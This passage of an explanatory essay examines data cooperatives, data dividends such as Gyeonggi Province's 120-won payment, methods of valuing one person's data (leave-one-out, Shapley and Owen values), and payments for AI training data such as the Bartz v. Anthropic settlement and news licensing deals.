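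Advertisers could buy similar profiles from data brokers, who did not pay the people profiled. Orange's *Selling one's behavioral data* examined five companies in this market, including Datacoup, and found that they had counted on the digital industry to respect the need for consent. If companies had needed permission for every record, the start-ups would have had something scarce to sell.

The essay's writer knew of no dataset built by paying people cash that was as large as those built by offering free services. Malik of Pool Data gave a much more optimistic account in 2022, claiming that more than 120 data unions had appeared, some with tens of millions of active users. He was selling payment systems to those unions, and he said they lacked the means to make millions of small payments. Both accounts could be true if many people had joined but earned very little.

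One solution, according to *Data Dividends*, is to combine a small payment with a useful service, such as a game people enjoy. The company could afford the payment because the service would be the main reason people signed up. Users would know they were selling their data, but most of what they received for it would still be a free app.

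## Why have data cooperatives stayed small?

The start-ups that bought personal data left each seller to take or leave the company's price. A data cooperative, an organisation that holds or licenses data on behalf of the members who own it, bargains for all of them at once. In theory it works like this:

1. People join and add their data to a shared pool, for example by linking an account or uploading medical records.
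2. They elect a board, which decides who may use the pool, for what purpose and at what price.
3. Buyers pay the cooperative, which covers its costs and then shares out the rest or spends it as the members choose.
4. If a buyer refuses the terms, the board withholds the whole pool.

The bargaining power comes from the last step. In the film example, ninety people who threatened to leave together could ask for up to $3.33 each, about seven times what Ana could get alone. *Data Driven Economy for All*, a 2020 talk by Feygin, Hecht and colleagues, argued for institutions that manage data collectively and distribute the gains. Vincent, one of the speakers, was studying "data strikes" of this kind.

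In the proposal published by Stanford HAI, Siddarth compared cooperatives to accountants and financial advisers, who have a duty to act for their clients. She expected members to receive money, services or recognition in return for their data. A data trust has a similar duty, but its trustees make the decisions. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) lists democratic control by members among the principles of the cooperative model.

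### A law to make companies bargain

Companies have no obligation to negotiate with data cooperatives. To change this, RadicalxChange, a foundation that grew out of the ideas in *Radical Markets*, proposed the Data Freedom Act, a draft law centred on collective bargaining. The first sketch dates from 2019 (Erichsen and Prewitt 2020, *Solving the Social Dilemma*). The draft would create *data coalitions*, which people could join to make joint decisions about their data. Coalitions would have a legal duty to act in their members' interests, and one person could belong to several.

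One coalition's sale can reveal things about another's members (the data externality), so the draft also provided for mediation, audits and profit-sharing between coalitions. According to Henderson and Prewitt's *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (2023), companies would have had to deal with coalitions to get the best recent data for advertising or AI training.

No legislature appears to have taken up the draft. RadicalxChange's *The Data Freedom Act* claims that it influenced the European Union's data strategy and an American bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. But the senators' bill would let people sue AI companies that use their work without permission, which is quite different from collective bargaining.

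Henderson and Prewitt, who support data coalitions, conceded in 2023 that they had "struggled to gain momentum" without a law. They did not expect one soon, because it would threaten powerful interests, and advised coalitions to grow large enough to earn politicians' attention. But coalitions need such a law in order to grow.

Prewitt also co-wrote the 2026 plan by Cochrane and colleagues for a legal duty to bargain. The plan's threshold for starting talks is low. An association could qualify with 25,000 members who use a company's product, or with members who together bring the company $1 million a year. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and arbitrators would choose one.

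At Meta's average revenue of about $40 per user, the two thresholds are equivalent, because 25,000 users bring in $1 million. If the arbitrators chose an offer that gave members a tenth of that revenue, the association would receive $100,000 a year, or $4 per member. One or two salaries would use up all of it. A much larger association could spread its costs over more members, but it could not raise the $4 per member without winning a larger share of the revenue.

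### Four attempts

Driver's Seat was the closest of the four to a data dividend. Hays Witt co-founded it in 2019 as a cooperative of ride-hail and delivery drivers, according to the DRK Foundation, which backed it. Its app collected data on members' hours and earnings, and the cooperative sold the combined data to local and state governments for uses such as transport planning. The app was free, and TechCrunch reported that the cooperative would pay drivers dividends from the proceeds of government contracts. There seem to be no published figures for its membership, its income or any dividend it paid, and it is unclear whether it still operates.

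The app also helped drivers directly. Witt told the Mozilla Foundation (*Gig workers find solidarity through data*) that members could see when work paid best and which platforms paid most, and that some switched platforms as a result. If this raised a driver's earnings by 50 cents an hour, the driver would gain $750 a year working thirty hours a week for fifty weeks, compared with about $96 at Datacoup's rate of $8 a month.

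MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, is still active. People store their records on its encrypted platform and decide which research projects may use them. Account holders can become members, who govern the cooperative at a general assembly and elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests. MIDATA pays no dividends and reinvests any profit in its services. Its paper *My Data* compares contributing data to giving blood and says such cooperatives "work best without financial incentives". MIDATA's home page gives no figures for membership or income.

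Salus Coop, in Spain, has a similar purpose. It describes itself as a citizens' cooperative for health research, and it set out to explore how people could govern their health data together and share it to speed up medical discoveries. The expected return was also better research, not money. The cooperative's current status is unclear.

The newest attempts concern AI training data. RadicalxChange has worked with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, the arts organisation Serpentine, King's College London and two law firms on a body to look after recordings of British choirs. The partners have created the legal and governance framework for deciding how AI developers may use the recordings, according to RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining*. RadicalxChange is also working with the OpenMined Foundation on a tool that would let news organisations control which AI companies train on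 their articles. Neither project appears to have announced a payment yet.

### Europe's Data Governance Act

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 gave legal recognition to data cooperatives that negotiate terms for their members. It included them in a new category of neutral go-betweens called data intermediation services. According to the European Commission's *EU register of data intermediation services*, an intermediary may charge for arranging an exchange of data, but it may not sell the data for its own profit or use it to develop its own products. It must also put any other business in a legally separate company.

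Few organisations have registered as data intermediaries. Privacy-Web's *DGA in de praktijk* counted 11 at the end of 2024 and 24 by late June 2025, and the Commission's register listed 33 by May 2026. The EU had expected between 100 and 150. National governments caused some of the shortfall. In May 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 18 of them for failing to tell it which authorities would handle registration.

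The register does not identify which intermediaries are cooperatives. Names such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate suggest that several serve businesses. Only two of the intermediaries are Spanish, and neither is Salus Coop. MIDATA is outside the EU. The act also set up a voluntary register for organisations that collect donated data for the public good, which might have suited a health cooperative better. By May 2025 only one organisation had joined it, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025).

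Open Future's *Data cooperatives in Europe* (2022) summarises a study whose researchers expected, before the act took effect, that it would change little for cooperatives. European privacy law gives rights over personal data to each individual, and members cannot transfer those rights to a cooperative. Any member can therefore still accept a platform's own terms, so the cooperative cannot promise a buyer that it controls the supply of their data.

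Henderson and Prewitt objected that the act treats intermediaries as marketplaces instead of giving them a duty to their members. This objection seems a little unfair, because intermediaries that serve individuals must act in those people's best interest. The act's greater weakness is that companies have no duty to negotiate with intermediaries.

The EU is now revising the act as part of a package to simplify its digital laws. In May 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft among member governments, proposed repealing the act and moving a lighter version into another law. Registration would become voluntary. An intermediary could run other services in the same company if it kept them functionally separate, and small firms would be exempt from that requirement. According to the draft, the existing rules are too strict for intermediaries to finance themselves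 sustainably.

These changes would reduce costs but would not bring in buyers. The same package could also make cooperatives' consent less valuable, because the governments' position would let companies process personal data to develop AI on the ground of "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this ground, although its legality is disputed. A cooperative can hardly charge for a permission that the buyer does not need. People could still object to the use of their data, and a cooperative could organise those objections, but only after companies had started using the data.

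None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

### Recruiting members

Even under a better law, a cooperative would still have to pay to find members, and it would have more trouble financing this than a start-up does. A start-up can raise venture capital, but investors usually want shares and control, which a cooperative reserves for its members. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reported that The Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hail service owned by its drivers, had raised only about $300,000, mostly as debt. Its rivals had spent years using venture capital to cut fares and raise drivers' pay.

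Recruiting groups that already exist is cheaper than signing people up one at a time. A choir can bring dozens of singers at once, and a newspaper can bring its whole archive. This may be the best reason to expect more from the AI training projects than from cooperatives that recruit individuals.

Dealing with buyers also costs money. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes Device Analyzer, an app that collected data from volunteers' phones for researchers, and which one of the paper's authors had helped to maintain. Staff had to transfer the data by hand and arrange contracts with each institution, which limited how much sensitive data the project could share. It has since closed. A cooperative will have the same problem if it checks every buyer carefully, which is much of what its members want from it.

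### Free-riding

People who never join a cooperative can still get many of the benefits it wins. If a city added pick-up zones because of data from Driver's Seat, every driver could use them. Cochrane and colleagues propose making this a legal requirement for privacy protections. If an association persuaded a platform to stop passing certain data to brokers, the platform would have to offer the same protection to all its users, though payments could go to members only. This arrangement is fair to people outside the association, but it leaves money as one of the main reasons to join, and the money may be only a few dollars a year.

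Members can also undercut their own cooperative. Because data is nonrival, they can contribute records to the pool and sell the same records elsewhere. Henderson and Prewitt describe the result as a race to the bottom, in which anyone who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first and for less. They also point out that no technical lock can fully stop people from copying information they can see.

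### Buyers with other sources

A buyer can usually get similar data from people outside the cooperative, for the same reason that one person's data adds little value. Driver's Seat faced an even closer substitute, because Uber and Lyft hold records of every trip on their platforms. New York already requires those companies to hand over trip data, so a city with similar powers would not need to buy it from drivers. The cooperative could still offer data the companies would rather not share, such as what drivers earn across several apps.

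RadicalxChange has drawn the same lesson and now argues that groups need to produce unique datasets to gain real bargaining power. The choir recordings are a test of this, because an AI company that wants choral music can choose other recordings unless these are better or legally safer. A news organisation may be in a stronger position, because nobody else has its unpublished material and its archive is hard to replace.

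### Members who want control

People who join a cooperative to control their data tend to turn down sales. Henderson and Prewitt observe that the data easiest to misuse, such as a person's real-time location, often fetches the highest price. An advertiser or insurer might pay more for health records than a university could, but MIDATA's members joined to support research. A board that respects its members' wishes will therefore often refuse the most profitable buyers, which keeps some cooperatives poor.

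Controlling data also takes effort. From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its data policies, but few took part and the company ended the scheme in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues blame the low turnout on the scheme's design, since users could only accept or reject the options Facebook gave them. Members of a cooperative can propose their own rules, so they may be more willing to vote, but most people have little time to study data policy.

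### Judging cooperatives by what they do

Defenders of cooperatives reply that payments are the wrong measure. Siddarth said in 2021 that such structures were already succeeding "in small ways". Her examples included Driver's Seat, groups in Taiwan that share data from pollution sensors, and Wikipedia. *Data protection beyond data rights* (2023) compares four kinds of collective data governance and finds demand for them in many countries and across political divides. It presents this as an opening for lawmakers to recognise such bodies. On this view, cooperatives have stayed small despite this demand because the law gives them too little support.

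This is a good defence of MIDATA and Salus Coop, which never promised to pay their members and so have not failed as data dividends. MIDATA gives people a real choice over the records they store with it, and it reports that SERO, a health app, has won two awards. The awards are evidence that the app is good, but little evidence of how much research the cooperative has made possible. Membership also gives people no control over the copies of their data that hospitals, insurers and technology companies hold.

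A stronger example is Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation that helps gig workers request their data from platforms and pools it to act in their collective interest. Powar and colleagues trace its approach to its founders' lawsuit against Uber, which the drivers won in the UK Supreme Court. The ruling entitled them to the minimum wage and paid holidays, which are worth far more than anyone has paid for a driver's data. Like the earnings advice from Driver's Seat, this help needs no buyer for the data, but it works best for people with a particular employer or platform to confront. It offers much less to the general public, whose data is spread across hundreds of companies.

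## How much is one person's data worth?

In February 2020 Gyeonggi Province, the region around Seoul in South Korea, paid a data dividend of 120 won (about ten US cents) to each of 360,782 local-currency cards, or about 43 million won in all. Residents can spend the money on these cards only in their own city or county. Gyeonggi Province (2020) announced the payment as a world first for a local government.

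The money came from selling data about how residents used the cards. According to Gyeonggi-do's *The virtuous circle of data value* (2020), each record held the user's sex and age band, the type of card, the weekly amount spent and the merchant's number, but no name. Universities, research institutes and companies could use the data to study, for example, how to revive traditional markets. The province subtracted the cost of processing the data from the income and divided the rest equally among the cards that residents had used between April and December 2019. Each card received 120 won, however little its owner had spent, so someone with three cards got 360 won.

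Gyeonggi avoided most of the obstacles that stopped Newsom and Yang. The cards belonged to a public scheme, so the province did not need a new tax or a willing technology company. It did need the consent of each city or county, and twenty agreed. Their consent was required because the agreement with the card operator treated the dividend as an additional service. Residents did not have to apply. But the payment came to only 13 won for each month of data, too little to matter to recipients. The province admitted the amount was small and hoped others would follow its example. It called the payment a "one-off pilot trial", and there seems to have been no second one.

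The governor at the time, Lee Jae-myung, is now South Korea's president. On 1 December 2026 he returned to the idea, asking his government to consider a data dividend for people who use AI for All, a service built on Korean models that is due to launch on 15 December. Lee wanted to attract people who are used to foreign AI and to reward them for producing data that improves the Korean models, according to *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister, suggested turning the data people share into reward points. People who use the service more would get more points, according to *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026). Neither man seems to have named an amount.

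Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, expect that a fixed payment for each search query or restaurant review would encourage some spam. They point out that any rule for excluding spam already puts a value on data, because excluding a contribution values it at zero.

Gyeonggi's research institute published a survey of 4,700 residents, who put an AI dividend at 100,000 to 500,000 won a month (경기연구원, *AI 공유부(富) 인지도 5.5%… 역량･소득 낮을수록 더 모른다*, 2026). The bottom of that range is more than 800 times what the province paid for nine months of data.

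### Revenue divided by users

Gyeonggi used the average-value method, which was easy because it had sold the data and knew the income. Companies like Facebook keep their data and sell advertising, so the usual calculation divides their total revenue by the number of users. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was about $112 per user in the United States and Canada, according to *A Dive Into Digital Dividends* (2019), a critical review by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

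Other ways of valuing a user give very different results. Microsoft reportedly paid $260 per monthly active user for LinkedIn, but that price reflected all the future income Microsoft expected, not just one year's. Douglas Melamed, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that a user was worth around $16 after allowing for the cost of acquiring the advertising, though he warned that the estimate was probably inaccurate.

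Robert Shapiro and Siddhartha Aneja applied the average method to the whole country, estimating how much of companies' revenue came from Americans' data. Vincent and Hecht report that Shapiro and Aneja called for half of that revenue to go to Americans directly or into infrastructure. If all of Facebook's North American revenue in 2018 had counted as data revenue, half would have been $56 per user.

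American Action Forum objects to counting advertising revenue as the value of data. Advertisers pay Facebook because people look at it, just as they pay television channels because people watch them. Part of the $112 is therefore payment for attention, and Facebook could still sell some advertising if it knew nothing about its users.

Data can also lose most of its value outside the company that collected it. When a subsidiary of the casino group Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, its most valuable asset was its customer loyalty programme, at nearly $1 billion. According to an official report, the programme would be hard to sell because another company would struggle to merge it with its own loyalty programme. Gregory Barber, an editor at Wired, tried selling his own location, health and Facebook data and received 0.3 cents.

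Barber's 0.3 cents is better evidence of what an individual can get by selling alone than of what his data was worth to Facebook, which could combine it with millions of other people's. American Action Forum concludes that platforms should control the data because their work on it adds more value than anything users invest. A government could accept that argument and still tax the income from the data.

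The same arithmetic works for AI companies. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July, meaning they would earn that much in a year if sales continued at the same rate. If the two companies gave up a tenth of it, or $10 billion, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would each get about $8 per year. Shared among the roughly six billion people who use the internet, it would be less than $2 each.

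Neither group matches the people whose data trained the models. Most ChatGPT users wrote little of its training text, and many people who wrote a lot of it may never use ChatGPT. If the $10 billion went only to the ten million people whose writing, code and pictures mattered most, each would receive $1,000. The average-value method doesn't determine which group to pay, and that choice changes the payment far more than a more precise revenue figure would.

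### Taking one person away

The simplest way to measure marginal value is called *leave-one-out*. Researchers train a model on everybody's data, train it again without one person's and compare the results. In the film example from the start, this gives 48 cents for Ana's ratings.

Leave-one-out works badly when people's data overlaps. Suppose a smaller film company has only three raters: Ana, her sister Bea, who likes exactly the same films, and Carl, whose tastes are different. The company would earn $60 with ratings from one or both sisters, and Carl's ratings would add $40. If only one sister leaves, the company loses nothing, because it still has the other's ratings. The leave-one-out values are therefore $0 for each sister and $40 for Carl, although the company would lose $60 if both sisters left. According to *Dealer* (2020), a paper on pricing data, leave-one-out can give a piece of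 data no value however important it is.

The *Shapley value*, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It imagines people joining one at a time, records how much income each person adds on arrival and averages the result over every possible order:

value of person *i* = (1 / *n*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of people, *S* is the group that arrived before person *i*, and *v* is the income the company can earn from a group's data. The sum covers all *n*! orders of arrival, or 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders for three people.

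| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Bea adds | Carl adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Bea, Carl | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ana, Carl, Bea | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Bea, Ana, Carl | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Bea, Carl, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Carl, Ana, Bea | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Carl, Bea, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$40** |

The averages add up to the full $100, and the sisters share the $60 that their tastes are worth. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) suggested using the method to divide profits among people who contribute data, and to set compensation after data breaches. *Dealer* says the method is appealing because it alone combines three properties: the payments add up to the whole income, people who contribute equally receive equal amounts, and the payments for two separate uses of the data can be added together.

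*Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019) shows how to use the Shapley value to calculate a dividend. Its example is a jigsaw puzzle that is worth something only when complete. If whoever placed the last piece got the whole reward, nobody would want to start, and everyone would hide a piece to place last. Under the Shapley value, each piece earns the same because each is equally likely to come last.

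Bax gives the example of a model that predicts by majority vote among past cases. A correct prediction earns $100, a wrong one loses $500, and a tie produces no prediction and earns nothing. Suppose the model has three people's records, and two match what happens next. The majority is right, so the company earns $100. Bax's formula gives $150 to each person whose record matched and minus $200 to the third. That person would owe money even if their record is accurate, because their case was an exception. Leave-one-out would value the third record at zero, since the vote would have been right without it.

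Computing an exact Shapley value is usually impractical for larger datasets, because it requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. Twenty people can form about a million groups, and forty can form more than a trillion. Bax found shortcuts for models that work by counting or voting, and others have found ways to approximate the value.

*Valuating User Data in a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2019) describes one approximation, which groups similar users, and tests it on film ratings. The users whose data was valued least tended to also give high ratings to unpopular films. Paying them less would make sense for a company that earns most of its money from popular films, but their ratings may be the only ones that help it serve other people with unusual tastes.

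### Why marginal value falls so low

If the hundred raters in the earlier company example all contribute equally, each person's Shapley value is exactly $10, the same as the average value. The first person to arrive adds $175, the second adds $125 and the hundredth adds 48 cents, and the hundred additions average $10. Leave-one-out treats everybody as the hundredth person, so it values each of them at 48 cents. The gap between 48 cents and $10 comes entirely from diminishing returns.

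One more person's data adds even less to a bigger dataset. *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (2022) relies on an upper bound under which adding one record to a dataset of *m* records can improve the model by at most a constant divided by *m*. With ten times as many records, the most the next one can add is therefore a tenth as large.

Overlap between people's data also lowers the price a company has to pay. Acemoglu and colleagues analysed this data externality in general terms, and the sisters illustrate how it might work. Suppose each would suffer $10 of harm if a company learned her tastes, and either sister's data reveals enough about the other to cause $8 of that harm. The company can earn $7 from knowing each sister's tastes. It offers Bea $10, which covers her harm, and she accepts. Ana has now lost $8 whatever she does, so she accepts $2 for the rest and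 ends up $8 worse off. The company has paid $12 for data that earns it $14 and does the sisters $20 of harm.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells what it learns. As the number of consumers becomes very large, the intermediary can keep the total value of the information, because other people's data predicts each consumer's behaviour so well that one person's refusal to sell hardly matters.

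A low market price is therefore poor evidence that data is worth little. Ana's $2 reflects the harm that Bea's sale had already done. Her price would still be $2 if the company earned $700 from knowing her tastes.

Jones and Tonetti emphasise that data is nonrival, which works in people's favour because a bookshop or a music service could use Ana's ratings too. If fifty companies in unrelated businesses each gained 48 cents from her ratings, the ratings would be worth $24 in all, more than the average value to the film company. Researchers who apply leave-one-out to a single company miss this additional value. The total would be smaller if the companies were competing for the same customers. Ana would also have to accept that fifty companies knew her tastes.

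### What formula payments would look like

A scheme that pays people by formula also needs a conversion rule, and the 2019 simulations by Vincent and colleagues compared several. Their ten datasets covered:

- finance (incomes, credit, bank marketing and house prices)
- medicine (heart disease and breast cancer)
- text (spam, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews)
- pictures of clothing

The training sets ranged from 242 records to about 420,000. The researchers used a neural network for the images and two simpler models, logistic regression and support vector machines, for the other data.

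Retraining every model without each record in turn would have taken far too long, so the researchers used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. To check the estimates, they retrained the models without each of a sample of 100 records per task. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects averaged 0.93 for logistic regression, 0.63 for support vector machines and only 0.24 for the neural network, though it was 0.79 for the neural network's fifty most influential records. Influence functions could identify the records that mattered most to the neural network, but payments to ordinary contributors based on these estimates would have been largely noise.

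Some records make a model worse, and the researchers assumed that a dividend program could not charge the people those records came from. They compared four rules for turning helpful and harmful effects into payments of zero or more. Suppose most records score between −1 (slightly harmful) and +1 (slightly helpful), and one bad record scores −100.

- **Shift** adds 100 to every score, so that the worst record gets nothing. Most people then have scores between 99 and 101 and receive almost the same amount.
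- **Clipping** pays nothing for harmful records. Everyone below zero gets nothing, and someone at +1 gets a hundred times as much as someone at +0.01.
- **Absolute value** pays for the size of an effect in either direction, because a harmful record can help developers to find mistakes. The bad record gets about a hundred times as much as one at +1.
- **Binning** pays people in the more helpful half twice as much as people in the other half.

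The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone receives the same amount, to 100, when one person receives everything. Incomes score 39.1 in the United States and 25.9 in Finland. The shift rule scored very low wherever each person supplied one record, while the absolute value and clipping rules scored around 80 on some tasks. In the census income dataset, the latter two rules would have paid a small group $25 to $50 each if the average payment had been $1.

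The Yelp and Amazon datasets were different because some people had written far more reviews than others. Even under shift, payments were very unequal and almost the same as a fixed sum for each review. When the researchers instead calculated payments per reviewer, adding up the effects of each person's reviews before applying shift, the payments became almost equal, with a Gini index that never rose above 1.6.

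Three of the datasets recorded people's age and sex, and one of them also recorded race. The researchers looked for cases in which one group's median payment was less than 80 per cent of another's, a threshold they borrowed loosely from American employment law. They found such a gap for every characteristic in each dataset under at least one rule. On average, the lower median was 24 per cent of the higher one under clipping, 56 per cent under absolute value and 70 per cent under binning. Under shift, the medians were almost equal.

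Besides the gap between men and women in the census dataset, absolute value gave people under 40 in a credit dataset 1.5 times as much as older people. Unequal payments might be justified if they rewarded effort, but people can't change their age to supply better data.

Equal payments may be as accurate as more complicated ones for many models. Jia and colleagues proved that when a learning method is *stable*, meaning that no single record changes the model much, dividing the value equally is a good approximation to the Shapley value. Many common methods are stable, and an equal division takes almost no computation.

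Vincent and Hecht later found that the result also depends on how much data from other people the formula assumes the company already has. They used batches of 200 artificial records and a version of the Shapley value that can give more weight to small or large groups. When the formula mostly considered adding a record to about 25 others, the most valuable record improved the model's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. When it mostly considered adding a record to about 175 others, the most valuable record improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. They also assigned a single value to each coalition of people, which takes much less computation because ten coalitions require only 1,024 models, however many members they have. Each coalition can then decide how to divide its payment.

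### Tracing a large model's answers

The models in these simulations were tiny next to a large language model, which learns from trillions of words. Vincent and Hecht describe a 2023 Anthropic study that used influence functions to estimate which training passages had contributed to a language model's output. A small fraction of passages accounted for a large share of the total influence, but the outputs the researchers examined still drew on many passages.

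Vincent and Hecht think it may be feasible to measure influence in enormous datasets, but that in practice nobody is likely to estimate one person's effect on a large language model. They also question whether the calculation would be worth the trouble, since each person's value must be very small when a model depends on millions or billions of people.

Whole categories of data are more practical to measure than individual contributions. A company can test the effect of removing all open-source code by training one more model, whereas testing every programmer separately would take millions of models. Under the tax that Vincent proposed in 2026, AI companies could reduce what they owe by accounting for their models' abilities. A company would list its data sources, show how it acquired each one and how heavily training relied on it, and run experiments with different mixtures of sources. Vincent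 would start with broad grades of evidence instead of exact scores.

These experiments can run into the same problem as leave-one-out. If news articles and encyclopedias cover the same events, a company might lose little by removing either one, just as the film company lost nothing when one sister left. To measure their combined value, it would have to remove both. Synthetic data, which is text written by another model, makes the accounting harder because auditors would also have to trace that model's sources. Vincent accepts that attribution will always be imperfect, since computing power and better algorithms also make models more capable.

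### The data or the method?

The calculations so far have divided all of the film company's income among the raters, as if the company had contributed nothing. The company can be treated as a participant too, since neither it nor the ratings earn anything without the other. If the company and its hundred raters arrive in random order, the company's Shapley value is $886 and each rater's is $1.14. If the raters arrive as one group, the group and the company have equal claims, so each side gets $500, which gives each rater $5. Bax uses this approach, known as the *Owen value*, for people who contribute data in groups.

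| Method | Value of Ana's ratings |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0.48 |
| Shapley value, with the company as a participant | $1.14 |
| Average of the $200 left after the company's costs | $2 |
| Owen value, with the raters as one group | $5 |
| Average revenue, or Shapley value among the raters alone | $10 |

The highest figure is about twenty times the lowest, even though all of them are based on the same ratings and the same model. A company deciding how much to offer Ana to stay should use the 48-cent figure, but a legislature deciding the public's share of the income has no reason to, because a legislature does not have to value each person's data as if that person were the last to join.

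One person's data adds little value to a large dataset, and better measurement will not change that. This helps explain why companies offer individuals so little and why Yang's members had so little bargaining power. But the conclusion that the public should receive little comes from the method of valuing data one person at a time.

Average value sets a different limit. Whatever formula a scheme uses to divide a company's income, the average payment cannot exceed the average value, so the scheme can pay some people more only by paying others less. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave away their entire $100 billion, ChatGPT's weekly users would each receive about $83 a year, less than the $96 a year that Datacoup offered its best-paid basic users. Each person would receive about $17 if the money were split among all internet users. Gyeonggi's 120 won was small for the same reason, because the province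 paid out everything left after costs and that was very little.

Larger payments would require fewer recipients or much more income. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion a year, a tenth of it would give 1.2 billion people about $83 each. But some of the revenue growth would probably come from more computing power and better algorithms, which would make the payment harder to justify as a return on people's data.

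## Who does get paid for data used in AI?

In the last week of November 2026, authors began to receive $2,203.56 for each qualifying book that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had downloaded from pirate libraries. These payments were the first instalment of a $1.5 billion settlement. AI companies also pay newspapers, the discussion site Reddit and thousands of specialists who write and grade training material. All these sums are far larger than Gyeonggi's ten cents, and they go to sellers who can refuse to sell.

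### The Bartz settlement

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. As the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training AI on legally acquired books without permission was fair use, a kind of copying that American copyright law allows, but that downloading pirated copies was not. He then let the owners of the pirated books sue together as a class, but only over the piracy.

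Anthropic's settlement of about $3,000 a book is a poor guide to the price of training data. Anthropic told the court that it had not used any part of the two pirate libraries to train a language model it had released commercially. The amount makes more sense as the price of avoiding a trial. Copyright law lets owners claim damages per work without proving a loss, so nobody had to estimate how much a particular book had improved Claude. These damages are usually at least $750 a work and can reach $150,000 for wilful infringement. With 482,460 books on the settlement's list, Anthropic risked owing between $362 million and $72 billion if it lost.

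A book qualified only if it met these conditions, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two libraries.
- It had an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent.
- Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration also came before the download, or within three months of publication.

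*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books, though that count includes duplicates. Many authors missed out on payment because of paperwork they had left to someone else. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost the payment for three of her books because her publisher failed to register them. The publisher still takes half the money for the two it did register. The Authors Guild (2026) has asked publishers to compensate authors in her position, and Macmillan has offered to do so. Owners of books that are not on the settlement list can still sue, but without timely registration they cannot claim the fixed damages that made this case worth settling.

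Owners claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent in a typical class action. Each book earns the same amount, however well it sold. The first instalment is about 70 per cent of the total, and the rest depends on Anthropic's last payment of $450 million plus interest, due within 30 days of its stock market listing on 19 November. A self-published author keeps the full amount. If a publisher still holds the rights to a trade book, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so the author's half of the first instalment is $1,101.78. Payment is delayed for books whose owners disagree about the split.

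If Anthropic had divided the same $1.5 billion among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each would have received $1.25.

### Licences for news

Newspapers can sell licences because they too own copyrights and can afford to sue. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to train its models on the paper's articles and use summaries of them in Alexa, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. Awful Announcing, a sports media website, reports that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, and that its three-year deal with Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, is worth $25 million to $30 million.

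These sums are large for data but small relative to the publishers' revenue. EMARKETER's *The New York Times cashes in on AI's hunger for premium news* puts Amazon's payment at close to 1 per cent of the Times's annual revenue. At $50 million a year, OpenAI's payments to News Corp would be about 0.6 per cent of the publisher's reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June 2026.

Publishers often sue one AI company while licensing to another. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft but licenses to Amazon, and Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) lists The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico as having deals with OpenAI while suing Cohere. A developer that buys a licence is partly buying protection from a lawsuit, but it also gets future articles. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) describes access to current as well as archived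 journalism, with permission to display it in answers. A developer can manage without any one archive, since several papers will have covered an event from 2015, but it is harder to answer questions about this morning's news without a supplier.

The payments go to the publishers. Employers usually own the copyright in what staff journalists write, so whether the journalists share in the licence fee depends on their contracts. Publishers too small to sue or to attract a buyer for their content need a law to help them, and California's failed news-payment bills were meant to provide one.

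### What Reddit's users received

Reddit gets paid for posts that its users wrote. In January 2024 it signed licensing deals worth $203 million over several years, according to Fortune (2024), and Google pays it roughly $60 million a year. Techdirt points out that users hold the copyright in their posts. But to open an account, they have to accept an agreement that lets Reddit license those posts to others without paying them.

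Users appear to have received nothing from the licence fees. Before its stock market listing in March 2024, Reddit let some of its most active users and moderators buy shares at the offering price. They had to invest their own money, but the offer was valuable because the share price rose sharply on the first day.

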